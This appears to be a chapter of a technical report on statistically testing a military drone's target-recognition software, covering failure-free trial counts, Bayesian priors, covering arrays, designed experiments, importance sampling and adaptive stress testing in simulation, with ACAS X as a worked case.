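The failure-free rule assumes that the trials follow the operational profile, so that each condition appears in testing about as often as it will in use. Stress tests deliberately break this assumption. If the drone's software fails in 20 of 100 scenes full of smoke, nets and decoys, the team has learned a lot about where it fails but can't conclude that it will fail in a fifth of scenes on operations. Littlewood and Strigini described stress testing software as much more useful for finding faults than for measuring dependability. The team therefore needs representative trials to estimate the failure rate and stress tests to find the weak conditions, and it should keep the two sets of results separate.

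An enemy who exploits a weak condition also changes the operational profile. Suppose the software misses half of all netted tanks at dusk but only 1 in 1,000 other tanks, and that 1 in 100 of the tanks the drone meets is a netted tank at dusk. Its overall miss rate is then about 0.6 per cent, so a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 100 is true. If the enemy then puts 60 per cent of its tanks under nets at dusk, the miss rate rises to about 30 per cent and the claim no longer holds, even though the original statistics were correct.

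If an enemy can exploit the algorithm's worst condition, a claim has to cover that condition as well as the average, which again requires close to 299 trials in every cell. In practice, the team has the resources to support separate claims only for the few conditions an enemy is most likely to exploit. Choosing those conditions requires knowledge of tactics, because the formula doesn't identify them.

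Violations of independence are harder to notice. A drone that circles a tank for a minute may record well over a thousand frames, but if the software misses the tank in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Suppose the team takes ten pictures of each of 30 vehicles and finds no errors. If all ten pictures of a vehicle always succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run 30 trials, not 300. It can then claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10, rather than the 1 in 100 that 300 independent trials would support.

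Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons why failures come in clusters. A system may enter a group of difficult inputs and stay there, an early failure may corrupt its internal state, or its surroundings may become steadily harder. All three could happen to the drone, for example if it flies into a smoke bank with a thermal camera that has stuck. They also show mathematically that, oddly, a failure-free test can sometimes justify less confidence than a test with some failures. A plausible reason is that isolated failures suggest the trials were independent, while an unbroken run of successes may only mean that the system stayed in easy conditions.

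Salako and Zhao also show that assuming trials are independent does not always make a claim too optimistic, but a team has to check whether it does in their case. They can start by counting a trial as new only when the vehicle, the place and the approach have all changed. Salako and Muhammad call the independence assumption "only approximate, at best" for driverless cars, even for decisions recorded within one narrow set of conditions (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026).

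Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with records that count failures without giving their type. For a safety monitor in a car, a log might record four failures in 50,000 decisions but not whether the monitor braked unnecessarily or failed to brake. They find that even cautious assumptions about the missing details can lead an assessor to make dangerously optimistic claims. The drone's test report avoids this problem because it counts each grade of error separately.

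The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. If the software fails on trial 250 and its developers retrain it, the first 249 successes belong to the old version. The repair may have introduced a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. A strict team would run another 299 trials on the new version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly expects some road testing for each version of a driverless car's software.

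### What prior knowledge can save

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. They estimate how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, then adjust those probabilities as results come in. When a test produces few or no failures, however, the conclusion may depend more on the starting probabilities they chose than on the trials.

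Zhao and colleagues use a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor gives only one piece of prior belief: the confidence θ that the failure rate already meets a design goal ε, which is stricter than the claim p that the test is meant to support. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that one statement, and the method uses whichever leads to the lowest final confidence. If the test has no failures, the worst case is that the system either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than the claim. The final confidence after n trials is then:

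θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's example of 275 million miles, with cars designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the cars meet this goal needs only 69 million miles without a death, while one who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

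For the drone, suppose the claim is fewer than 1 failure in 100 and the design goal is 1 in 1,000. A team that starts 90 per cent confident in the goal needs 83 failure-free trials instead of 299. At 50 per cent it needs 326, and at 10 per cent, 569. The method saves trials only if the team starts more than about 56 per cent confident. The comparison is a little loose, because Bayesian confidence is the probability that the claim is true, while ordinary confidence limits how often bad software would pass. Decision-makers tend to use the two in the same way, however.

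A failure during testing can cancel the reduction in test miles that comes from prior confidence in a system. For a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the system meets its design goal needs about 186 million miles if nobody dies. After one death, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

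The conclusion then depends on whether 90 per cent is a reasonable starting point. In a car, much of that confidence could come from a simple safety system that stops the vehicle and that engineers can check by conventional means. The drone's recognition software has no similarly simple, checkable part that can tell a tank from an ambulance. The team could instead point to the developer's record. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a company's last n products all succeeded and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90 per cent, the developer would need eight earlier products that had all met a similar goal in use. The products would also have to be alike in relevant ways, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

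Littlewood and Strigini also show how easily an assessor's conclusion can come from the starting belief rather than the test. Suppose a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and an assessor concludes that it has an even chance of running for another million hours without failing. In their examples, the assessor must have put that chance at close to 50 per cent before the test began. An assessor who started with no opinion would put it at about 1 in 1,000 after the same test.

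Pooling saves trials by treating similar conditions as one. The drone's team might decide that tanks and tracked troop carriers look alike in clear weather and combine their results. If it pools 100 cells and runs 300 trials, each cell gets three. The overall claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100 would be sound, provided the trials match the mix the drone will meet, but the software could still be missing half the vehicles in one cell. Three trials would fail to reveal that weakness one time in eight, so the team should not pool conditions that an enemy can choose between.

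Applying results from one place to another is also a form of pooling. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a company has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and wants to make the same claim about another. If the company is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, it needs no further driving. If it is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if it is 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the first city. A 20 per cent doubt requires so much more driving because miles already driven in the first city can't remove it.

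The brigade is moving from dry lowland to snow-covered mountains, and few people who have seen Maven's results in snow would be even 80 per cent sure that the mountains are no harder. If the team is 90 per cent confident in the design goal but no more than 10 per cent confident that snow is no harder than farmland, the worst-case confidence in the claim for snow is zero, however many trials it has run in the lowlands. The team would do better to set the lowland results aside and run 299 new trials over snow, but it would first have to find a snow-covered test site.

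## Choosing a small set of conditions that covers their combinations

The drone's test team can stage about 2,100 scenes before the brigade leaves, far fewer than the roughly one million combinations of conditions in its table. But a failure rarely depends on all ten factors at once. If the software misses tanks under nets at dusk, it probably misses them whether the operator is watching one drone or four. Any test with a net at dusk could reveal that weakness, and the same test can cover dozens of other pairs. Combinatorial testing means choosing tests so that every pair of levels, or every group of three or more, appears in at least one test.

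### How many factors a failure needs

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examines 329 error reports from a large NASA system that stores and analyses scientific data, and counts how many conditions had to hold at once to cause each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when it is on high power and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two. The paper compares these counts with earlier ones for medical devices, a web browser and a web server.

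*Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, adds figures for network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance program. The table gives the share of failures that need no more than the stated number of factors to trigger them.

| Software | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
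|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

No failure in these data needed more than six factors, but the data have gaps. Researchers planted the faults in the collision-avoidance program, and only 109 of 342 medical recalls came with enough detail to count the conditions. The table also leaves out undiscovered failures, which may well need more factors.

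Kuhn and colleagues concluded that if no fault needs more than n factors to trigger it, testing every combination of n factors is as good as testing everything. They said this holds only if each factor has few distinct values and the software's behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but says it may not find every defect.

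### A small covering array

A covering array is a set of tests in which, for any t factors, every combination of their levels appears at least once. With t equal to two, it covers all pairs. Four factors with two levels each have 16 combinations, but NIST publishes an array that covers all their pairs in five tests. Filled in with conditions for the drone, it looks like this:

| Test | Light | Terrain | Camera | Enemy measures |
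|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Midday | Farmland | Colour | None |
| 2 | Midday | Forest | Thermal | Net |
| 3 | Dusk | Farmland | Thermal | Net |
| 4 | Dusk | Forest | Colour | Net |
| 5 | Dusk | Forest | Thermal | None |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their levels. For light and enemy measures, for example, test 1 has midday without a net, test 2 has midday with a net, tests 3 and 4 have dusk with a net, and test 5 has dusk without one.

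Four tests would be too few, because each column would have to contain each level exactly twice, and there are only three ways to split four tests into two pairs. A fourth column would therefore be identical to one of the other three or its reverse, and those two columns would never show all four combinations.

Suppose the software fails whenever a tank is under a net at dusk. Tests 3 and 4 then fail and the others pass. Test 5 also takes place at dusk and test 2 also uses a net, so neither condition alone can be the cause. Dusk with a net is the only pair of conditions that tests 3 and 4 share, so the team can investigate that combination.

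The array doesn't cover every group of three. If the software fails only when the colour camera films a green net against green crops, all five tests will pass, because none of them combines farmland, the colour camera and a net.

### The drone's ten factors

The drone's table has ten factors with four levels each. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so the table contains 720 pairs of levels. The factors also form 120 groups of three with 64 combinations each, which makes 7,680 triples. Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. Sixteen tests would cover all the pairs if no pair were repeated, and 64 would cover all the triples if no triple were repeated.

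Some repetition is unavoidable. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 21 tests as the smallest possible array for seven four-level factors, so ten factors need at least 21. The team can build an array of 28 by hand. They start with the 16 tests that cover all pairs of five four-level factors, then make the sixth factor copy the first, the seventh copy the second, and so on. This misses only the pairs in which a factor and its copy have different levels. Twelve more tests cover those, one for each ordered pair of different levels, with the first five factors set to the first level in the pair and the last five set to the second.

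Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) consider a table of this shape in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, an article with the same title as the later guide. Their software covers all triples of ten four-level factors in 151 tests, while random choice needs about 914. If the team can tolerate some gaps, the advantage is smaller, because 151 random tests would cover about nine triples in ten.

The size of an array grows roughly in proportion to v<sup>t</sup> log n, where n is the number of factors, v the number of levels and t the size of the groups, so adding factors increases it slowly. In an example from Kuhn, Lei and Kacker with five levels per factor, covering all groups of four takes 3,019 tests for 20 factors and 3,749 for 30. The drone's team could add camera angle and the number of vehicles in view, both missing from its table, with few extra tests. Increasing the group size adds many more.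 With 20 factors, covering groups of three takes only 444 tests, compared with 3,019 for groups of four.

The same article shows that a team may miss faults if it tests only pairs. In the collision-avoidance program, tests of all pairs found 53 per cent of the planted faults, and the researchers had to test groups of up to five to find them all. Covering everything from pairs to groups of six took 17,000 tests. A computer ran them in minutes because a formal model of the program supplied the right answers. At 50 scenes a day, the drone's team would need 340 days to run that many.

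Some tests in an array may be impossible to run. Fog never occurs with long shadows, but one of the 28 tests combines them. NIST warns against simply deleting such a test, because it may be the only one that covers some other pair, such as fog with a decoy. The team can replace it with two tests, one with fog in different light and one with long shadows in different weather, which brings the total to 29. Free software can also build an array that leaves out any combinations the team forbids.

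Other levels can hide a failure. Seven of the original 28 tests have no radio link, so nothing reaches the operator's screen and a missed tank looks the same as an empty field. The team should record the boxes on board the drone as well as on the screen.

One run per test is also too few for the drone, because each combination covers many different scenes. If the software misses the tank in half of them, a test with one scene has a 50% chance of showing no misses, while a test with ten independent scenes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the software misses the tank in only one scene in ten, the ten-scene test would still show no misses about a third of the time.

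### Whether few factors are enough for learned software

The finding that failures tend to involve only a few factors comes from software that people wrote. NIST suggests that failures may follow this pattern because few branches in a program (the points where it checks a condition and chooses what to do) depend on many variables at once. In avionics software from two aircraft models, 74 per cent of 7,685 branch conditions involved one variable, and 98 per cent involved three or fewer. A neural network that detects tanks combines all the pixels through a very large number of weights, with no branch for dusk or for nets. NIST's explanation therefore doesn't apply to it, and only experiments can show whether the finding does.

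*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) tested image and language classifiers under one or two changes at a time, such as blur and brightness at several strengths. It then trained a second model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four changes. Across five tasks, the aggregate error was below 7 per cent, and the method cut the number of runs by 60 to 80 per cent. This suggests that combining three or four changes does not regularly produce failures unrelated to those from one or two. But a low aggregate error can hide a single disastrous combination that an enemy could exploit.

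In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) looked at individual failures instead of averages. They put 1,500 questions about photographs to four vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. They altered the pictures in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, which gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations for every question. In the two strongest cases, both Qwen models, 26 to 29 per cent of the questions that survived each change on its own failed under at least one combination. One model correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained some wrong characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were made.

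Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests on those questions failed, so an average would have looked excellent. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90 per cent failed again, so few of the failures were due to chance.

Covering arrays did poorly in this study. Each array covered all pairs in 25 tests per question, but found only 53 to 57 per cent of the questions that had a weakness. Starting with the strongest changes found 65 to 68 per cent in the same number of tests, and ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80 per cent. This may be because each failure depended on the picture as well as on the changes. The picture is in effect another factor, with more levels than any array can list. Everyday photographs are very different from drone footage, but the drone's team has the same problem with its scenes. It could likewise start with the conditions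 in which similar software has failed, such as snow in Maven's case.

In the study, 11 to 14 per cent of the Qwen questions that passed every individual change and all 25 combinations at full strength also failed at some milder setting. So even if the drone's software finds a tank through thick smoke at night, the team still has to test it in thin smoke at dusk.

The method suits agents less well because their behaviour depends on the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues report mixed results even for an older planning program, which ran on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Tests of all pairs of inputs found more than 80 per cent of some kinds of planning fault, but only about half of the faults in the program's engine and interfaces. NIST has a tool that covers different orders of events, but its user must list the events beforehand. Richard and colleagues argue that established test methods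 require testers to divide up or bound the range of possible behaviour, so that a sample can represent the whole. This is harder when an agent chooses its own sources and builds each step on the last.

### Measuring what the data already cover

Testers can also count the combinations in data they already have. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* explains how to do this for any existing set of tests, and the same method works for training images once somebody has labelled each with its terrain, weather and so on. The drone's table has 719 possible pairs, leaving out fog with long shadows. If the developers have images of every pair except those that involve snow-covered mountains or falling snow, they are missing 71 pairs, and their coverage is 648 out of 719, or 90 per cent. The list of missing pairs would be more useful to the brigade than the percentage, which is high even though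 none of the training images show snow.

Counting a pair as covered after one image is also lenient, since a network may need hundreds of images to learn from. The team could set a minimum number per pair and then compare the training images with the test images. If every pair in the test also appears often in training, a good score is weak evidence that the software can handle unfamiliar combinations.

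Some researchers measure coverage inside the network. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that respond strongly to at least one test input, and is modelled on the older practice of counting which lines of a program the tests have run. Wan and Wang cite an evaluation in which higher neuron coverage did not reliably mean finding more defects. Arif and colleagues object that such measures don't correspond to changes that are meaningful to people or account for how those changes combine. A commander could not tell from a neuron coverage of 95 per cent whether any of the tests included snow.

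### Measuring effects and mapping gaps

A covering array helps the team find out that nets at dusk cause trouble, but not how much. For that, US operational testers use design of experiments, a branch of statistics that chooses conditions so that the results show how much each factor matters. The drone's team might stage 100 scenes in each of four conditions, each with one tank, and count how many tanks the software finds:

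| | No net | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Midday | 95 | 90 |
| Dusk | 88 | 50 |

Adding a net lowers the score by 5 tanks in 100 at midday and by 38 at dusk. The difference of 33 is the interaction, the extra loss from combining nets with dusk beyond their separate effects. With 100 scenes per condition, its margin of error is about 14 either way, so the interaction is almost certainly real. If the team had used nets only at dusk, it would have seen the score fall from 95 to 50 without knowing which change was responsible. The Air Force's missile test had the same flaw.

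The design works because each level of one factor appears equally often with each level of the other. A covering array has to include each combination only once and can repeat some more than others, which keeps it small but makes it poor for estimating effects. Small balanced designs can't always separate effects either. Four tests can balance three two-level factors, but the levels of the first two then determine the level of the third, so the team can't distinguish the third factor's effect from an interaction between the first two.

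Unlike both of these methods, instance space analysis distinguishes between scenes in the same cell of the table. In a 2019 article for The Conversation, the mathematician Kate Smith-Miles describes MATILDA, an online tool that her team built for this analysis. The tool describes each test case by measurable features and plots it as a dot on a flat map. The map shows the regions where an algorithm does well or badly, and the gaps where nobody has tested it. Smith-Miles objects to judging algorithms by their average performance because a doctor using one that is 89 per cent accurate can't tell whether the next patient is among the other 11 per cent.

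For the drone, the features might be how many pixels a tank fills, how much of it is hidden and how much it stands out from the ground. Two scenes of netted tanks at dusk could therefore be far apart on the map. Smith-Miles says the map also allows "a good guess" about results in the gaps, but her example is route-finding, and recognition software can fail in conditions that fall between two in which it works. The drone's team should use the gaps to choose new scenes, not to predict their results.

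A covering array suits the start of a programme, when the team has many factors and little idea which of them matter. Design of experiments is better once the team has narrowed the list to a few factors that may matter and the commander needs to know how much they reduce performance. Instance space analysis needs many results to plot, so it comes later, or can start with data from an earlier programme.

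The drone's team could use all three in its six weeks. It might build one array from levels inside the operating domain and another that adds the outside levels it can stage, such as a lost link. At ten scenes per test, the two arrays would take at most 580 scenes, or about 12 days. An experiment on the two most damaging factors would take another 400 scenes and eight days. Mapping the results needs no flights. The remaining 1,120 scenes would be enough to attempt a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100 in three conditions other than snow.

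## Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator is a program that draws the ground, light, smoke and vehicles, and passes each frame to the drone's real recognition software as if it came from the camera. It might run as many scenes in an afternoon as the drone's team can stage before the brigade leaves. It can also vary the order and timing of events, which a table of fixed conditions leaves out. For example, the software might cope with smoke and a sharp turn separately, but lose a tank if the drone turns just as the smoke clears.

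### What random simulation costs

The simplest approach is Monte Carlo simulation. The team draws the conditions for each run at random, as often as they would occur in use, and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p, then n runs produce about np failures. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its square root from one batch of runs to the next, so the relative error of the estimated rate is:

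√(p(1 − p)/n) / p ≈ 1/√(np)

To bring the relative standard error down to 10 per cent, the team needs np to be 100, or about 100 failures. If the failure rate p is 1 in 100,000, that takes about 10 million runs. At a minute a run, one computer would need 19 years. To be 95 per cent confident of landing within 10 per cent of the true rate, the team would need about 38 million runs. The rule for failure-free trials requires only about 300,000 runs, but it gives just an upper limit on the failure rate and leaves the team with no failures to study.

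Nearly all of those 10 million runs are wasted. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* notes that, for vehicles following one another, random tests based on normal driving may use almost the whole budget on safe cases. Arief (2025), in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, gives a figure of five years for validating the failure rates that aircraft must meet, with 16 simulations running in parallel.

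### Importance sampling

The team can make failures more common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If f(x) is the probability of run x in real use and g(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, the estimated failure rate is:

(1/n) × Σ 1<sub>F</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) × f(x<sub>i</sub>) / g(x<sub>i</sub>)

The term 1<sub>F</sub> equals one if the run fails and zero otherwise, so the formula adds up the failures, each weighted by f/g. A failure that the team has made 1,000 times more common gets a weight of 1/1,000.

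Suppose the software misses a tank only when smoke drifts across it while the drone's thermal camera is stuck. In use, smoke appears in 1 run in 100 and the camera sticks, independently, in 1 run in 1,000, so both happen in 1 run in 100,000. In the simulator, the team gives each a 50 per cent chance, so both happen in a quarter of runs. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001/0.25, or 0.00004. In 300 runs the team should see about 75 failures, which gives an estimate of 75 × 0.00004/300, or 1 in 100,000. The relative error is 10 per cent, the same as for 10 million runs at the real-world rates.

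The method saves runs only if the team has guessed the right cause. Suppose glare from a wet road also makes the software miss a tank, in 1 of every 100,000 runs that have neither smoke nor a stuck camera. Only about 75 of the 300 runs have neither, so the team will almost certainly not see this failure and will report about half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If glare does cause a miss in one of those runs, that one failure has a weight of almost 4 and pushes the estimate above 1 in 100. Reijsbergen, in a thesis on simulating highly reliable systems, warns that a badly chosen distribution can even give the estimate infinite variance.

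An engineer's guess about causes can also undermine the test's independence, because the guess often comes from the people who built the system. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, object to common shortcuts for this reason. They first train a program to find failures, then use what it has learned to choose the altered distribution.

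### Steering the simulation towards likely failures

Adaptive stress testing is one way to train such a program. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game in which a learning program controls the surroundings and tries to make the system fail. For the drone, it would work like this:

1. The team defines a failure, a measure of how close a run came to one, and the probability of each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a puff of smoke.
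2. The simulator starts from a fixed scene. At each time step the learning program chooses the disturbances, and the simulator works out what happens next.
3. Each choice adds the logarithm of its probability to the program's score. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
4. If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a fixed reward. If it ends without one, the program loses points according to how far it was from a failure.
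5. The program repeats this thousands of times and favours the choices that have led to high scores.

The program uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one route to a missed tank needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, while another needs two with a probability of 0.9 and one of 0.0001. The first route scores −6.9 and the second −9.4, so the program chooses the first, which is about 12 times more likely. The reward for a failure must outweigh these penalties, or the program may choose a likely run in which nothing goes wrong.

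The program needs the measure of closeness to learn anything from a run that did not fail. The drone's software draws a box around an object when the object's score passes a threshold, so the team could use the gap between the score and the threshold as the measure. If the threshold is 0.5 and a little smoke lowers a tank's score from 0.9 to 0.6, more smoke is worth trying.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search for the learning. It stores the choices made so far as a branching tree. At each branch it usually takes the choice with the best average score, but choices it has seldom tried get a bonus so that it tries them too. When it reaches a point it has not visited before, it finishes the run with random choices and uses the result to update the averages for the choices that led there.

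The program does not need access to the inner workings of the system or the simulator, so it would suit a military buyer whose contractor won't hand over the code. In the version for sealed software, the program picks the seeds, which are the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so testers can replay a failure exactly and send it to the developer.

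Lee and colleagues look for likely failures because some failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming driver can swerve into a car at the last moment, and no software could prevent the crash. On a battlefield, however, the other driver may be trying to cause a crash. If the program used probabilities from peacetime data, it would avoid the moves an enemy would choose. The drone's team could score weather and equipment faults by their probability but let the program choose any enemy measures that the enemy has the equipment and time to carry out.

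### The search for near-collisions in ACAS X

ACAS X is software that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They had only the compiled program, so they could not see its internal state. They counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

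Their simulator placed two aircraft, both with ACAS X, in starting positions drawn from a statistical model of American radar records. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction from ACAS X. After a first instruction, the pilots carried on as before for five seconds and then obeyed perfectly. Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 seconds from each of 100 starting positions, and the search found a near-collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per starting position, it found one from 25 of 100. Random simulation with the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters found none.

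Many of the failures depended on timing, and few had a single cause. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other. The testers considered some failures of little practical importance because they required such odd flying, such as a pilot first doing the opposite of the instruction and then obeying it.

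A more important failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and then an instruction to climb at the same rate, which did not separate them. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, so the finding was less useful to them. But the search had no information about the problem, so the finding is good evidence that the search could find real faults.

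Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same random seeds and rewarded the program when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. Some ACAS X failures happened because it alerts pilots later than TCAS. This spares them many needless alerts but can leave too little time if an aircraft is climbing fast. The designers had to weigh those rare encounters against everyday ones. RTCA, an American standards body for aviation, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the case for it.

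Each time the developers retrain the software, the drone's team could use the paired search to look for tanks that the old version found and the new one misses.

### A failure, the likeliest failure and a failure rate

A search can produce three kinds of result, and people often mistake one for another. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat them as separate tasks: falsification, most-likely failure analysis and failure probability estimation. For the drone, they might look like this:

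| Result | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | The software misses a tank if the drone turns sharply in smoke with a stuck camera | How often this happens |
| The likeliest failure found | Among the misses found, the most probable involves a dirty lens at dusk | How much all the other failures add up to |
| An estimated failure rate | The software misses 1 tank in 1,000 in the simulated mix of conditions | Which conditions cause the misses, and whether an enemy can make them common |

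The search of ACAS X found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions. When a later version was run through about six million simulated encounters without a search, about 1.7 in every 10,000 ended in a near-collision. The first figure is roughly 1,000 times higher because a program chose the pilots' movements to cause near-collisions. It would therefore be badly wrong to report an 18 per cent collision rate, or to reject the drone because a search made it fail in 18 scenes out of 100.

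Comparing versions of the drone's software by their most likely failure can also mislead. Suppose version A has one way of failing, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, and version B has 1,000 separate ways of failing, each with a probability of 1 in a million. A's most likely failure is 100 times as probable as B's, but B fails ten times as often overall, in 1 run in 1,000. Developers can use the most likely failure to decide what to fix first, but to choose between versions they need to estimate the overall failure rate.

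Some methods aim to provide all three. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a quick statistical model to the runs completed so far and use it to decide which slow simulation to run next. The model guides the search for failures and for the likeliest one, and importance sampling then estimates the failure rate. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers how to search for failures and estimate their probability. MIT Press plans to publish it in November 2026. The book also covers formal methods, which can sometimes prove that a failure is impossible, as researchers have done for some collision-avoidance networks.

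### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near-collision from 82 of the 100 two-aircraft starting positions, but they don't claim that those positions were safe. Either no near-collision was possible from there, or the search missed it.

A search for failures can easily miss them, as a study of ships suggests. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a program to steer two simulated ships so that a third, equipped with collision-avoidance software, would hit one of them. The program caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic cases. When they changed the software to avoid other ships by turning to port instead of starboard, the same program caused only 19 collisions. After more training against both versions, it caused collisions in 55 per cent of cases with either version. Much of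 the apparent improvement had arisen because the program was first trained against software that turned to starboard.

The drone's team would face the same problem after every repair. If it reran an old search on the repaired software and found fewer failures, it couldn't tell whether the software had improved or the search was out of date.

Different search methods also miss different failures. Sitorus and colleagues compared three learning methods, which caused collisions in an average of 67, 65 and 52 cases over five training runs each. But in one case where the target ship was faster than both attackers, only the method with the lowest average found a collision, by cutting across at a wide angle and turning sharply. Running several methods is therefore worthwhile, but a training run usually took more than five days on 64 processor cores, which is a long time for a team with six weeks.

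The team can test its search by planting failures. Someone outside the search team alters copies of the software so that, for example, one ignores tanks seen from behind through thinning smoke. The search team then runs its usual search without knowing what has changed. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the real software has a failure the simulator can reproduce. If the search finds nine in ten planted failures but nothing in the real software, that chance falls to about 9 per cent. If it finds only one in five planted failures, the chance falls only to about 44 per cent.

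This calculation assumes that real failures are as easy to find as planted ones. People tend to plant failures they can imagine, so the team should include some that occur only when several unlikely events happen in a particular order. The team also needs to plant quite a few, because if a search finds all of 20 planted failures, the team can conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the search finds at least 86 per cent of failures like them.

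### Checking the simulator against real flights

Armed forces have published little about using such searches on their own systems. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, proposes borrowing a search tool called OpenSBT, which its developers tried on automatic emergency brakes with the car-parts maker DENSO. The tool would look for jamming or spoofing that defeats a drone's navigation or target recognition, rather than for crashes. The white paper describes the search mechanism as directly transferable, and it probably is. But a brake simulator has no model of a jammed radio or a tank under a camouflage net, so an army would have to build one and check it separately. The white paper reports no military trial.

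A search also makes simulator errors more serious, because it will exploit any flaw that earns a reward. If simulated smoke has a hard edge that real smoke lacks, and the software loses track of tanks behind hard edges, the search may return hundreds of failures that could not happen in real smoke. Random simulation would encounter that edge only occasionally.

The ACAS X simulator could produce false failures and miss real ones. It left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so it probably made sudden swerves look more likely than they are. Some encounters also began from positions that aircraft might never reach. Its sensors had no noise and its pilots always obeyed the system, so the search could not find any near-collisions caused by sensor noise or by pilots who disobeyed. Pilots are hard to simulate in general, as DARPA's developers found when they moved their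 dogfighting software to a real aircraft, the X-62A.

The drone's team should check the simulator against reality before using it to search for failures. Stanford University's *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, a course on these methods, covers fitting and validating the model before looking for failures. The team could begin with single parts of the simulator, such as how much light gets through ten metres of smoke, and compare them with measurements from the range. It would then rebuild whole scenes. By the end of its earlier trials, the team will have staged up to 980 scenes, and for each it can record the light, the smoke, the drone's path and the position of every vehicle. It can then run the software on the simulated version of a scene and see whether the result matches the live one.

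The simulator's results have to match the range's scene by scene. The software could find 80 of 100 tanks in both but miss different ones in each, and a search in that simulator would lead the developers to the wrong repairs. The team should also set some scenes aside. If it adjusts the simulator until all 980 match, it will have no scenes left to test whether the simulator can predict a new one.

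After the search, live trials can correct its results. The team has 223 scenes left after the 897 for its three claims of fewer than 1 failure in 100. It could use 100 to restage randomly chosen misses that the simulator predicted, and another 100 to restage scenes in which the simulator predicted success. Only the second group can expose failures that the simulator did not predict, though teams may be tempted to skip it because nothing seems wrong there.

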